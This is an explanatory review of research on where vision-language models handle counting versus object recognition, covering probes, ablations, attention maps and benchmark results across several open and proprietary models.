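# Locating counting and object recognition inside vision-language models

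## How vision-language models process an image, and what a probe measures

A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network that takes an image and some text and answers in text. VLMs can caption photographs, read charts and answer questions about pictures. Classification, or recognition, means stating what kind of object an image contains. Enumeration, or counting, means stating how many objects of a kind it contains. A person who recognizes the dogs in a photograph can usually also see that there are three, but VLMs often name the dogs correctly and give the wrong number.

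Vision-language models miscount even small numbers of objects. In *Counting Circuits*, Che, Xue and colleagues (2026) generated images of one to ten black dots on a white canvas and asked three open models to count them. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, got 76% right, and 96% of its answers were within one of the true count. The older LLaVA-1.5-7B got 24% right. These figures cover only counting, and a black dot gives a model very little to recognise.

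In *Can Vision-Language Models Count?*, Sengupta, Moradinasab and colleagues (2025) studied how open models miscount synthetic shapes. They suggested that later work could use "interpretable probes" to identify the network components responsible for enumeration versus classification, but did not try this themselves. It is not obvious that such components exist or that a probe could find them. A probe is usually a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations, the numbers the network computes on its way to an answer. A probe alone cannot show what a component is responsible for. Probing also requires access to a model's internals, so it relies on open models, and Sengupta and colleagues caution that larger proprietary models may fail in other ways.

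### From patches to an answer

A vision-language model given a 512-by-512-pixel photograph of three dogs and the question "How many dogs are there?" first cuts the image into a grid of square patches. If each patch is 16 pixels wide (sizes vary between models), the grid has 32 rows of 32 patches, or 1,024 in total. The model turns each patch into a vector, which is a list of numbers. The grid doesn't depend on what the image shows, so its lines cut through ears and tails. A dog 160 pixels across spreads over about a hundred patches, and where two dogs touch, a single patch contains parts of both.

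The vision encoder then passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer updates every patch's vector using information from the other patches, so by the end the vector for a patch of brown fur can also encode that the fur belongs to a dog. Representing the dogs as three separate things is called individuation. The design does not set aside one vector per dog, so if the network individuates them, it must have learned to.

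The connector, a small network, then maps the encoder's vectors into the input space of the language decoder. Some connectors also merge neighbouring patches, and merging four at a time would leave 256 vectors for the photograph. The connector's output vectors are the image tokens, which the language decoder processes much as it does words.

The decoder receives one long sequence: usually some standing instructions, the image tokens, the question, and a marker that opens the model's turn. It too is a stack of layers, and each layer contains a number of attention heads. For every token, a head computes a set of weights over the tokens available to it and copies across a mixture of their information in those proportions. Qwen2.5-VL-7B has 784 such heads in its decoder, 28 in each of 28 layers. A layer also contains a feed-forward network, which transforms each token's vector separately. All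 these outputs are added to the vector that entered the layer:

$$x_{\text{out}} = x_{\text{in}} + \sum_{i=1}^{H} a_i + m$$

Here $a_i$ is the contribution of head $i$, $H$ is the number of heads in the layer, and $m$ is the contribution of the feed-forward network. The running total passed from layer to layer is called the residual stream. Because each head contributes one term to a sum, a researcher can remove or replace a single head's term without changing the rest of the layer.

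The output layer turns the last token's vector into a score for every word in the vocabulary. In the simplest setting, the highest-scoring word becomes the answer. If the model answers "four" for an image of three dogs, any of three errors could have produced that answer. The encoder may have mistaken the fence post behind the third dog for another dog. The decoder may have received accurate information about the three dogs but failed to combine it, or combined it correctly and still given the wrong word the highest score.

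In most of these decoders, a token can draw only on the tokens before it, and the image tokens typically come first, as Sengupta and colleagues note. The image tokens' activations are therefore identical at every layer whether the user goes on to ask what the animals are or how many there are. These tokens may represent kind and number differently, but a difference in processing that depends on the task can appear only in the tokens after them.

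### Counting contains a recognition step

Alghisi, Roccabruna and colleagues (2025), in *[De|Re]constructing VLMs' Reasoning in Counting*, give a formal definition of the task. For an image $\mathcal{I}$ and a question $q$, the correct count is

$$f(\mathcal{I}, q) = |\{\, o \in g(\mathcal{I}) \mid \text{match}(o, q) \,\}|$$

The function $g$ takes the raw pixels and returns the collection of objects in the image. The function $\text{match}$ keeps the objects that fit the class in the question and any attributes it mentions, such as a colour. The vertical bars denote the number of members. If the question is how many dogs are on the lawn, and the lawn has three dogs, a cat and a ball, $g$ returns five objects, $\text{match}$ keeps three and the answer is 3. The collection has to be a multiset, in which identical members count separately, because otherwise two indistinguishable dogs would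 count as one.

Alghisi and colleagues split counting into object identification, which finds the set of targets, and a second step, which returns the number of targets. They call only the second step "enumeration". That word usually has a broader meaning, so "tallying" is a less confusing name for the step.

Under this definition, counting depends on recognition, which complicates the search for separate components. Deciding whether an object matches "dog" is recognition, so a model that lost all ability to tell dogs from cats could not reliably count the dogs on this lawn. Naming does not require tallying in the same way, because one recognisable dog is enough to justify the word "dog", whether or not there are two more behind it. If the abilities separate at all, one would expect them to share some processing, with some parts that serve only tallying and others that serve only naming,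 such as those that choose the word "dog" over "wolf" when the question does not supply it.

Counting tests differ in how much recognition they require. When every object in the picture is a black dot, $\text{match}$ is almost trivial, and the difficulty lies in telling the dots apart and tallying them. Crowded objects are harder to tell apart, and Alghisi and colleagues suggest that a model may count too few when objects share a patch. They also point out that most VLMs handle counting as a single end-to-end problem. The steps in this analysis of the task, $g$ and $\text{match}$, may therefore not correspond to anything inside a model.

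### Reading activations and changing them

To probe for number, a researcher runs a few thousand labelled images through the model, records the activations at one layer, and fits a classifier that predicts the count from them. A linear probe computes $\text{softmax}(Wh + b)$, where $h$ is the activation vector, $W$ and $b$ are learned weights, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If the probe does well on new images, the count is decodable at that layer. A second probe on the same activations can test for the kind of object. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, trace the method's popularity to language research of the 2010s that tested whether properties such as sentence length could be extracted from a layer. They also urge care about what the mere presence of information shows.

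Probe accuracy needs careful interpretation because the probe itself can learn the task. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) gave each word a random label and trained probes to predict the labels, which they could do only by memorising. On the real task, identifying parts of speech from the activations of a language model called ELMo, a linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy, against 71.2% on the random labels. A probe with one extra layer reached 97.3% on the real task and 92.8% on the random one, so its high score reveals much less about ELMo. Hewitt and Liang call the gap between the two scores selectivity. Accuracy and selectivity can rank a model's layers differently. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second gave higher selectivity (31.4 points against 26.0). The same problem arises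 when researchers use probes to locate counting in a particular layer.

A simpler control shuffles the labels across examples, so that an image of three dogs may be labeled "seven". A probe trained on these labels should do no better than chance on new images. *Refit the Probe* (2026) gives an example from small sequence models: on a task with two possible answers, the shuffled control stayed at 50%, while the real probes reached almost 100%. But this control doesn't show which property the real probe uses. In pictures of equal-sized dots, the total dark area increases with the number of dots, so a probe could score perfectly by using area alone. *Excess Separability* (2026), which uses probes to detect whether a model has seen test questions in training, therefore requires a second control, the best classifier that can be built from surface differences alone. Its literature review adds that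 a failed probe is weak evidence that the model doesn't represent a property, because the property may be encoded in a form that a linear probe can't detect.

Activation patching changes the model's computation by replacing some of its activations. Che and colleagues pair an image of three dots with a nearly identical image of five. They run the model on the five-dot image and save its activations. They then run it on the three-dot image and, at one layer, overwrite the activations of chosen tokens with the saved ones. If the answer changes from three to five, those tokens carried information about number that later layers used. This inference holds only if the two images differ in little besides number. Comparing counting with recognition would require a second set of pairs, such as three dogs and three cats, patched at the same layer and tokens.

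Ablation removes a component's contribution and measures how much worse the model performs. Setting the contribution to zero is crude because later layers may then receive inputs unlike any they met in training, and the model can fail for that reason alone. Che and colleagues replace a head's output with its average over a dataset, which removes only what varies from image to image. The choice of dataset therefore matters a lot. If every image shows dogs, the average still carries "dog", and the model may still name the object after an ablation that should have prevented it. An ablation with no effect is also hard to interpret because networks often contain backup heads that can do the same job.

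The logit lens takes an activation from a middle layer and feeds it into the model's output layer, skipping the layers in between, to produce a ranking of words. If "three" rises in the ranking at some layer, the number is by then encoded in a form close to the model's answer. Earlier layers may encode the quantity in a form that matches no word, which the logit lens would miss.

### What "responsible for" would require

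If a component is responsible for counting, it seems reasonable to expect that it carries information about the number, that changing this information changes the model's answer, and that removing the component makes counting worse. A probe tests only the first condition, and the model may not use information that a probe can decode. Even a component that meets all three conditions might be one that every visual task relies on. Sengupta and colleagues wrote "enumeration *versus* classification", and to support that contrast, an ablation must selectively impair one of the two tasks. The same ablation therefore has to be scored on both tasks, in the same model and preferably on the same images.

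Neuroscience has a standard for this, the double dissociation. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, describe it as damage to one region that impairs one function and spares another, together with damage to a second region that does the reverse. Here is how it might look in a VLM, with invented numbers:

| Component ablated | Counting accuracy | Naming accuracy |
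|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 95% |
| A | 50% | 94% |
| B | 79% | 60% |
| C | 45% | 55% |

Component A looks like a counting component, but its row alone would be weak evidence, because counting is the harder task for this model and any mild, general damage might hurt the harder task first. Removing component B hurts the easier task and leaves counting almost untouched, which rules out that explanation. Together, A and B form a double dissociation. Removing C harms both tasks, which is expected if C performs the recognition step inside counting, but also if C is a head that copies any kind of visual information to the answer. Testing a third task, such as reading a printed word, would help tell these apart.

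Research on human vision gives limited support to the idea that counting and object recognition are separate modules. *The componential nature of arithmetical cognition* cites studies in which each extra item adds 50 to 80 milliseconds to the response time for small sets, and 250 to 350 milliseconds beyond four items. Many researchers have read this jump as a switch between two systems. Demeyere, Rotshtein and Humphreys, in *The Neuroanatomy of Visual Enumeration*, examined 41 patients with brain damage and tied trouble with small and large sets to different lesion sites, but this separates two kinds of counting and doesn't address recognition. Simultanagnosia comes closer to separating counting from recognition. Dalrymple, Barton and Kingstone (2013) explain in *A world unglued* that patients with this disorder can recognise single objects but see only one at a time, so a patient shown a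 comb and a ruler perceives one or the other. That would make counting a scene very hard, but the disorder is usually explained as a deficit of attention, which would disrupt much besides counting. *Enumerating the forest before the trees* cites masking experiments in healthy people that separate individuating objects from identifying them, which is perhaps the most relevant division for VLMs. The split between small and large numbers is also disputed. Vetter, Butterworth and Bahrami (2008), in *Modulating Attentional Load Affects Numerosity Estimation*, found that a demanding second task badly hurt accuracy on small sets too, and they favour a single mechanism. Che and colleagues cite a mathematical account that also needs only one mechanism, in which a system with limited capacity does best to represent small numbers exactly, because they come up most often, and to approximate the rest.

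A search for separate components can also fail because the wrong units are tested. Saha and colleagues trained recurrent networks on 11 simple cognitive tasks and tried to separate two of them: responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and judging which of two stimuli was stronger. In one type of network, ablating sets of individual neurons gave a score of 0.00 on their index of double dissociation. Ablating directions in the activation space, each of which can involve every neuron a little, raised the score to 0.47. Counting and naming might likewise use the same attention heads but occupy different directions in those heads' outputs, in which case ablating whole heads would not reveal the separation. Saha and colleagues also split the activations of image classifiers into "content" and "style", but they judged the split by which images it grouped together and did not test how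 ablation affected behaviour. Their "content" includes both object identity and spatial layout, so the experiment does not separate which objects are in a picture from how many there are.

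## What wrong counts and attention maps reveal

Researchers can learn something about how a model counts without looking inside it, by changing one thing in a picture and seeing how the answers change. Sengupta and colleagues started with 50 white images, each containing up to 50 non-overlapping black discs. They then redrew each image, changing either the shape, colour or texture of the objects or the colour or texture of the background. The objects stay in place, so a striped version and a plain version need the same tallying. If a model does worse on the striped one, the error probably arises before the tallying, when the model finds the objects or decides which of them match the question.

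They tested four open models on accuracy and mean relative count error. Accuracy is the share of exactly right answers. Mean relative count error measures how far off the answers are by averaging $|\hat{c} - c|/c$ over all images, where $c$ is the true count and $\hat{c}$ is the model's answer.

A model that answers 27 when an image shows 30 discs is wrong, but its relative error is only 0.10. Relative error grows with the number of objects. On images that vary only the objects' colour, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's relative error is 0.08 for fewer than ten objects and 0.40 for 40 to 50.

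Sengupta and colleagues also varied the question, with what they call a prompt ladder. The first prompt asks for the number of "distinct objects". For textured backgrounds, later prompts name the objects' colour, then their shape, then the background pattern. For textured objects, they name the colour, then the pattern, then both, and finally both plus the shape. The table compares accuracy at the first and fifth prompts.

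| Model | Textured background, first → fifth | Textured objects, first → fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 9.0% → 14.7% | 17.2% → 9.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 18.2% → 23.9% | 24.0% → 13.2% |
| InternVL3-9B | 21.3% → 20.2% | 25.4% → 17.8% |
| Kimi-VL-A3B | 16.9% → 23.6% | 27.2% → 23.0% |

Detail helps three of the four models when the background is busy, but it hurts all four when the objects are busy. The largest Qwen model loses the most, at 10.8 points.

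Results on a background of bubbles suggest why detail in the prompt helps. When the prompt asks for "distinct objects", the models count the bubbles too, which is arguably a fair reading of the question, and their relative errors are between 0.85 and 1.21. When the prompt asks for white objects, the errors fall to between 0.18 and 0.30. The word "white" specifies which objects to count, so at least here the gain comes from the matching step.

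For textured objects, Sengupta and colleagues propose that several attributes at once overload the model, which they call a "cognitive sink". A more mundane possibility is that the descriptions fit the objects badly. The default colour in these prompts is "blue-green", and it isn't obvious whether a patterned disc counts as a blue-green object. Under either explanation, the model fails before it starts counting. An odd result from Kimi-VL also points to an earlier failure. When the prompt names only the colour, the model's error is at most 0.14 for nine object textures but 0.70 for crosshatching.

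### The kind of object changes the count

Alghisi and colleagues placed one to nine shapes on a black nine-by-nine grid. They used four shapes in six colours and kept the positions the same for each kind of target. They named the target in the question, as in "How many red circles are there?", and listed the possible answers, so a random guess would be right 11.1% of the time. The seven models' accuracy ranged from 20.5% for CLIP, an older model that matches images with captions, to 74.9% for PaliGemma 2.

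They then calculated the standard deviation of each model's accuracy across shapes and across colours. For InternVL3, it was 11.5 points across shapes and 2.2 across colours. Shape mattered more than colour in every model, though in PaliGemma 2 the difference was tiny (1.54 against 1.46). Averaged over all models and colours, accuracy was about 58% for circles and 47% for squares.

This result is surprising because every object in these pictures is a target, so a model could ignore the word "squares" and count every object. Perhaps the models check each object against the word anyway, which would make recognition part of how they count. Or perhaps squares on a grid line up and run together in a way that circles don't, which would be a failure of individuation.

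Distractors give a cleaner link to recognition. Alghisi and colleagues added other shapes to images of large magenta circles, and the average loss grew as the distractors came to resemble the target:

| Distractor | Shares with the target | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Small red star | nothing | −14.0 points |
| Large red star | size | −15.9 points |
| Large magenta star | size and colour | −19.3 points |
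| Large red circle | size and shape | −23.1 points |

If a model matched perfectly and erred only in tallying, red circles should be no harder for it than red stars. The pattern doesn't hold in every model. Small red stars lowered Qwen2-VL's performance the most, and InternVL3 improved with three of the four distractors. But even InternVL3's gain shrank as the distractors grew more similar, and with red circles it lost 2.2 points.

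The same study provides evidence against crowding being the main problem. Five of the seven models counted clustered objects more accurately than scattered ones. PaliGemma 2 did much worse on clusters, scoring 59.8% on them and 77.6% on scattered shapes. Each shape had its own grid cell, though, so the clusters were only mildly crowded.

Recognition can also interfere with counting. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested models on altered versions of familiar subjects, such as animals with three legs, and found that prior knowledge of a subject biases them towards the wrong count. The models may recognise the animal and then give its usual number of legs instead of counting.

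A larger benchmark seems to contradict the link between kind and count. In *NumerosityVLM*, Fu, Li and colleagues (2026) generated 10,800 images of 1 to 100 apples, butterflies or human figures and tested seven open models, whose accuracy ranged from 15.6% to 84.0%. They used partial omega squared to estimate how much of the variation in accuracy each factor explains, and found 0.325 for the choice of model and 0.001 for the category of object. The effect of model choice partly reflects the range of models tested, from CLIP, released in 2021, to models from 2025. The tiny effect of category is harder to reconcile with the results of Alghisi and colleagues, who also tested InternVL3-8B. The most likely reason for the difference is that Fu and colleagues asked only "How many objects are in this image?", which doesn't name a kind of object for the model to match.

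Another test simplified the objects in stages. The four stronger models averaged 77.8% on the full pictures, 72.1% on flat silhouettes, 77.7% on coloured dots and 80.9% on grey dots. So a model can count well without recognisable objects when the question doesn't name a kind of object.

In another condition, Fu and colleagues tested whether models judge number by the total area that objects cover. When they held that area constant, accuracy rose slightly in the stronger models and by 12 points in the weaker ones. This rules out total area as the only cue, but models could still use the size of individual objects. If the total area is constant, each object must shrink as the number grows, so a model could infer the count from the size of a single apple.

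The studies disagree about where counting goes wrong. Sengupta and colleagues blame visual grounding, the link between words and parts of the image, partly because models trained to reason at length counted no better. That is weak evidence, since the Qwen reasoning model often looped without giving a number on images with more than ten objects. Fu and colleagues trained linear probes at each layer and could read the count from early in the vision encoder, in both strong and weak models. The strong and weak models diverged only in the late layers of the language decoder, which suggests the trouble lies in turning that information into an answer. Alghisi and colleagues also probed each layer and traced most of the error to the output layer. Fu and colleagues describe their probing as correlational. Another weakness is that they trained the probes on dots of constant size, so the early layers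 may encode the area the dots cover rather than their number.

### How well models counted in late 2026

The best models now count far better than the ones above. *Give the Model a Finger* (Jia, Geng and colleagues, October 2026) tested nine models on dots and photographs. For each model, it estimated the largest number of dots up to which accuracy stays at 80% or more. This limit ranged from 3 dots for Grok 4.20 to 150 for both Gemini 3.7 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with Qwen3-VL-8B at 6 and Claude Sonnet 5 at 20.

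Photographs are harder for the models, which scored between 59% and 92% on images with 2 to 10 objects from a set called PixMo-Count. On images with 8 to 80 objects from FSC-147, a standard set of photographs for counting, they scored between 11% and 52%, and even the strongest fell to about 20% when there were more than 60 objects. Among newer models, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 92.8% and Gemini 4 Neon 92.3% on the *Object Counting Benchmark*, which the computer-vision company Roboflow updated in November 2026. Its questions test recognition as well as counting, such as how many intact capsules remain in a blister pack (22) and how many workers are standing or kneeling on a rebar grid (8).

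Jia and colleagues also let the models have a program draw a numbered tag at a chosen point, look at the tagged image, add more tags and then answer. This rarely improved accuracy. On PixMo-Count, tags clearly helped only Qwen3-VL-32B, whose accuracy rose from 66% to 79%. But the tags show what kind of mistake a model made. On the FSC-147 photographs, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite skipped 38 of every 100 objects and double-counted about 4. When the researchers secretly erased a correct tag from dots or photographs, Gemini 3.7 Flash tagged that object again in 84% of runs. This is good evidence about the model's procedure, but it doesn't identify which layers or heads carry it out.

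These results limit what we can learn about the best models by studying open ones. Qwen3-VL-8B, typical of the models whose internals researchers study, scored 11% on the same FSC-147 photographs on which Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 52%. The stronger models may also count differently. Even when asked for only a number, Gemini 3.7 Flash wrote a median of 480 hidden reasoning tokens, rising to 3,146 for images of 150 dots. It may therefore do some of its counting over many written steps, which a probe on one forward pass would miss.

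### Where the attention goes

An attention map is a heat map of the image showing which patches the decoder drew on when it produced an answer. Raw attention weights can mislead, because a head may put weight on a patch that makes no difference to the output. Sengupta and colleagues therefore multiply each weight by a gradient, which measures how sensitive the loss on the answer is to that weight. For layer $\ell$ with $H$ heads, they calculate

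$$R^{(\ell)} = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H} A_h^{(\ell)} \odot \max\bigl(0,\, G_h^{(\ell)}\bigr)$$

where $A_h$ holds the attention weights of head $h$, $G_h$ holds their gradients, and $\odot$ multiplies the two entry by entry. They add the identity matrix, so that each token keeps some of its own information, rescale each row to sum to one, and multiply the matrices of the last several layers together. The row for the answer token then gives a relevance score for every patch. They also made maps with Grad-CAM, an older gradient-based method, and measured how far the highlighted areas overlap with the objects.

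On textured backgrounds, naming the objects' colour and shape increased the overlap and reduced the errors for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Kimi-VL. With textured objects, more detailed prompts kept the overlap high, but the error started to rise again after the third prompt. The maps followed much the same pattern for images with fewer than 10 objects as for those with more than 30, although the models made far larger errors on the images with more than 30. If the models miscounted because they failed to attend to the objects, one would expect the maps to get worse as the number of objects grew.

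However, overlap is a coarse measure, because a map that covers 40 discs gets the same score whether the model represents them as 40 separate objects or as one speckled region.

A broader test found almost no relationship between the shape of a model's attention and whether its answer was right. In *Where Reliability Lives in Vision–Language Models*, Mann, Saravanan and colleagues (2026) pooled 3,090 questions, about a third of them on counting, across three open models. The correlation between correctness and the number of separate attention clusters was 0.001. Attention still mattered, since hiding the most-attended 30% of patches lowered accuracy by 8.2 points in LLaVA-1.5 and 11.3 points in PaliGemma. The number of clusters is a bit odd as a measure for counting, because a model that attends to six scattered objects ought to have scattered attention.

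Mann and colleagues also compare counting and recognition in a single model, which few studies do. Qwen2-VL-7B scored 87.4% on yes-or-no questions about whether an object is present and 28.8% on counting. The two tests used different images, and random guessing would get half the yes-or-no questions right, so this only confirms that counting is harder for the model.

A model can attend to the right part of an image and still give the wrong answer. Vo and colleagues overlaid Qwen2.5-VL-7B's final-layer attention on their altered pictures and found that the model attended to the relevant details, such as the legs of a three-legged animal, but still miscounted them. *Seeing but Not Believing* (2025) describes the same mismatch between attention and answers in visual question answering more generally.

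### Changing the attention

Sengupta and colleagues went a step further and altered the attention weights as the model ran. They tried five methods. Amplify doubles the weights on image tokens, and suppress halves them. Focus cuts the weights on text to almost nothing. Balance rescales the weights so that 40% of the attention goes to the image. The fifth, mask-guided amplification, uses a separate segmentation model, SAM 3, to outline the objects. If $\rho_j$ is the fraction of patch $j$ that objects cover, the new weight from token $i$ to token $j$ in head $h$ is

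$$\tilde{A}_{h,i,j} = \begin{cases} 2\,A_{h,i,j} & \text{if } j \text{ is an image token with } \rho_j > 0.1 \\ 0.5\,A_{h,i,j} & \text{if } j \text{ is any other image token} \\ A_{h,i,j} & \text{if } j \text{ is a text token} \end{cases}$$

and each row is then divided by its sum. Suppose a token gives 10% of its attention to objects, 30% to background and 60% to text. Afterwards the shares are about 21%, 16% and 63%. A variant leaves the background weights alone.

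They applied these changes to the early, middle or late layers of the decoder, or to all of them, using the textured-background images and a sample of FSC-147 photographs. The table gives accuracy for mask-guided amplification with the background suppressed.

| Layers changed | Qwen3-VL-8B, synthetic | Kimi-VL, synthetic | Qwen3-VL-8B, FSC-147 | Kimi-VL, FSC-147 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 32% | 22.0% | 16.0% |
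| Early | 36% | 29% | 20.0% | 18.4% |
| Middle | 10% | 24% | 12.0% | 16.3% |
| Late | 35% | 30% | 26.0% | 14.3% |

Sengupta and colleagues' results support a weaker claim than their conclusion that guidance from object masks is the critical factor for improvements that generalise. Changing the late layers improved Qwen3-VL-8B by two points on synthetic images and four on photographs, but made Kimi-VL slightly worse on both. Qwen2.5-VL-7B started at 19% and scored between 18% and 20% with every version of the mask-guided method. Sengupta and colleagues report no error bars for these differences.

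Even a large, reliable gain would not show that the late layers do the counting. The mask gives the model the objects' locations, which is a good part of identifying them, and clearer information about the objects could help with almost any question about the picture. The best results on the synthetic images came from two opposite schedules, one that weakened attention to the image in early layers and strengthened it in late ones, and one that did the reverse. Both raised Qwen3-VL-8B from 33% to 37% without any mask, so we cannot infer from the gain which layers do the counting.

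Qwen3-VL-8B's middle layers are sensitive to how much attention the image gets. Doubling attention to the image throughout the model cut its counting accuracy to 7%. Doubling it only in the middle layers, with balanced attention elsewhere, cut accuracy to 8%, while doubling it only in the late layers left accuracy at 33%. But Qwen2.5-VL-7B stayed at 19% under the same middle-layer change, and Sengupta and colleagues scored only counting. If Qwen3-VL-8B also lost the ability to tell whether the objects were circles or stars, its middle layers would seem to carry visual information in general.

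## Probes on the vision encoder, the connector and the language decoder

*Response Wide Shut?* (Chandhok, Fan and colleagues, 2025) measured both counting and recognition in the same models, unlike the work of Sengupta and colleagues. Probes trained on the output of the vision encoder, the connector and the language decoder show roughly where each kind of information becomes harder to recover.

They tested coarse recognition, which means telling apart 15 everyday classes such as dogs, boats and bicycles, and fine-grained recognition, which means telling apart 15 breeds of dog or 15 species of bird. For counting, they used computer-generated scenes of one to four objects from a test set called PaintSkills. One of the two coarse recognition sets also came from PaintSkills, so the counting and recognition tests partly used the same style of image.

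### How the probes work

LLaVA-1.5's encoder produces 576 vectors per image, one for each patch, but a simple probe takes a single vector. Chandhok and colleagues therefore averaged them:

$$\bar{h} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} h_t$$

Here $T$ is the number of tokens and $h_t$ is the vector of token $t$. They then fitted a separate linear probe (a logistic regression) to this average for each task at each place in the model, keeping the model's own weights fixed.

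Averaging the patch vectors discards much of the information about where things are, but it can preserve the area they cover. Suppose every patch of dog had the same vector $d$ and every patch of background the same vector $b$. If dogs fill a fraction $p$ of the image, the average is $pd + (1-p)b$, and a linear probe can recover $p$. If the dogs are similar in size, the probe could get the count from area alone, as with equal-sized dots.

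Chandhok and colleagues tested the decoder's output in two ways. They trained a probe on the average of the output token vectors, and they checked the model's text answers to multiple-choice questions such as "How many dogs are there in the image?" On photographs of everyday objects, the probe was 95.0% accurate on InstructBLIP's output, while only 70.0% of the text answers were correct. The output vectors distinguished objects that the model often failed to name correctly.

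On counting, the probe and the model's text answers score almost the same. Both reach 81.0% for the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 and 82.0% for InstructBLIP. If the averaged tokens include the answer itself, the probe may just learn to identify the number the model has already written, and then it could hardly do better than the text. *RepProbe* (2026), which studies counting repeated actions in videos, avoids this problem by probing the last token of the prompt, before the model writes anything. The model's output layer applies a linear map to the same vector, so a linear probe is no more powerful than the model's own readout. On clips with many repetitions, Qwen3-VL's answers were off by 13.43 on average and the probe's by 3.54. Equal scores for probe and text may therefore reflect which tokens the probe used more than what the decoder contains.

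Chandhok and colleagues also ran the shuffled-label control on LLaVA-NeXT, the successor to LLaVA-1.5. The counting probes fell to 23.8% at the encoder and 25.7% at the connector, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four counts. At the decoder's output, the control scored 9.0%, which is strange because a probe that has learned nothing should still get about a quarter right if the four counts are equally common. The paper doesn't explain this. The close match with the text answers gives some reassurance about the real counting probe at the output, but the control does not.

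### Counting and recognition in the same model

These are the results for the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5. Each recognition score is an average over two datasets.

| Task | Encoder probe | Connector probe | Decoder-output probe | Text answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse recognition | 98.0% | 97.5% | 92.8% | 93.6% |
| Counting, 1 to 4 | 93.0% | 94.0% | 81.0% | 81.0% |
| Fine-grained recognition | 92.1% | 88.0% | 30.0% | 27.3% |

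The connector preserves nearly all the information the probes can detect. Most of the loss appears between the connector and the decoder's output. Accuracy at the decoder's output is 5.2 points lower than at the encoder for coarse recognition, 12.0 points lower for counting and 62.1 points lower for fine-grained recognition.

These drops aren't directly comparable because the tasks have different numbers of options. Counting accuracy could fall by at most 68 points, from 93% to the 25% that guessing would give. Every recognition set has 15 classes, so chance is 6.7% and fine-grained accuracy could fall by 85 points. Chen, Frank and Kementchedjhieva (2026), in *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability*, faced the same problem with probes for 10 colours and 708 kinds of object, and compared only how the two scores changed across layers. Another solution is to calculate how much of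 the above-chance accuracy survives:

$$\text{share kept} = \frac{a_{\text{output}} - c}{a_{\text{encoder}} - c}$$

Here $a$ is the probe's accuracy at each place and $c$ is chance. Counting keeps $(81.0 - 25)/(93.0 - 25)$, or 82%, of its above-chance accuracy, while coarse recognition keeps 94% and fine-grained recognition 27%. The order of the tasks doesn't change, but counting loses about three times as large a share as coarse recognition, whereas its raw drop is 2.3 times as large.

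The correction depends on the right value for chance. Vicuna, the language model inside LLaVA-1.5, scored between 7.7% and 11.6% on three of the recognition sets without seeing any images, so 6.7% is about right. The shuffled control for coarse recognition reached 15.5% at the decoder's output, but if that were used as chance, the corrected figure would still be 94%.

The decoder loses information about more than number. Probe accuracy for number falls from 93% to 81%, but the same model loses far more information about breeds and species, so the fall doesn't by itself show that the decoder has a faulty counting component. The model also loses more than subtle details about species. By name, the 15 bird species fall into six groups, including three albatrosses and four auklets. If all the species were equally common, a probe that could identify only the group, and then guessed among its members,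 would get 40% right. The probe on LLaVA-1.5's output got 34.1%.

BLIP-2, an older model, is an exception. Its counting probe scored 96.6% at the encoder, 95.3% at the connector and 26.0% at the decoder's output, so the decoder received information about the count but did not carry it to the output. Counting kept about 1% of its above-chance accuracy from encoder to output, while coarse recognition kept 71% and fine-grained recognition 38%. This may not be a selective loss of number, because BLIP-2 had no instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow requests, and Chandhok and colleagues suspect that it often fails to understand the question. InstructBLIP, its instruction-tuned relative, has almost the same counting score at the connector (95.6%) but reaches 82.0% at the output. The two use different language models, so tuning may not be the whole reason for the difference.

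The fine-grained results for these two models are erratic. From BLIP-2 to InstructBLIP, the output probe's score falls from 58.1% to 28.5% on dogs but rises from 20.5% to 60.7% on birds. Because these changes are so large, the exact ratio between the counting loss and the fine-grained loss is not very reliable.

A larger decoder helps recognition somewhat. For LLaVA-NeXT on dog breeds, the output probe scored 37.5% with 7 billion parameters, 37.0% with 13 billion and 51.3% with 34 billion, while the connector probe stayed near 87%. For LLaVA-1.5, going from 7 to 13 billion parameters raised the output probe's score on dog breeds from 25.9% to 37.3% but lowered it on counting from 81.0% to 73.0%. The counting test had 2,160 images, so the choice of test images is unlikely to explain the eight-point fall. The decoder's performance on the two tasks may depend on different things, but this evidence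 comes from one pair of models that differ in many ways.

### Training data or a weak encoder?

Chandhok and colleagues blame the fine-tuning stage that trains the connector and decoder to work together. Only about 1,100 of LLaVA's 665,000 fine-tuning examples (0.17%) concern dog breeds. The researchers argue that the language model probably already contains information about the breeds, since text-only models do well at fine-grained classification, but has had little training in linking that information to visual vectors.

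Their results on spatial relations fit this explanation. About 35% of the same data concerns the arrangement of objects. When the task is to say whether one object is above, below, left or right of another, LLaVA-1.5's accuracy rises from 50.2% at the encoder to 61.0% at the output. However, averaging removes much of the information about position, so the low score at the encoder may come partly from the probe. They also didn't test the explanation directly by retraining a model with more examples of breeds or counting.

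*Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) tested Qwen3.5-27B on objects built from 10 to 15 coloured blocks, shown from two opposite sides. The model had to report the number of blocks of each colour, and one wrong count made the whole answer wrong. It got 3.0% of the objects right. Fine-tuning only the language decoder on 800 examples, with the encoder and connector frozen, raised this to 68.6%. The visual vectors must therefore have contained most of the information needed, and the decoder could learn to use it.

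In *Eyes Wide Shut?*, Tong, Liu and colleagues (2024) had blamed the vision encoder instead. They looked for pairs of images that look clearly different but that CLIP, the source of LLaVA-1.5's encoder, represents as nearly identical. LLaVA-1.5 scored below chance on the 300 questions they wrote about the differences. They sorted the differences into nine patterns, including "quantity and count". CLIP and LLaVA-1.5 mostly did badly on the same patterns, with a correlation above 0.7.

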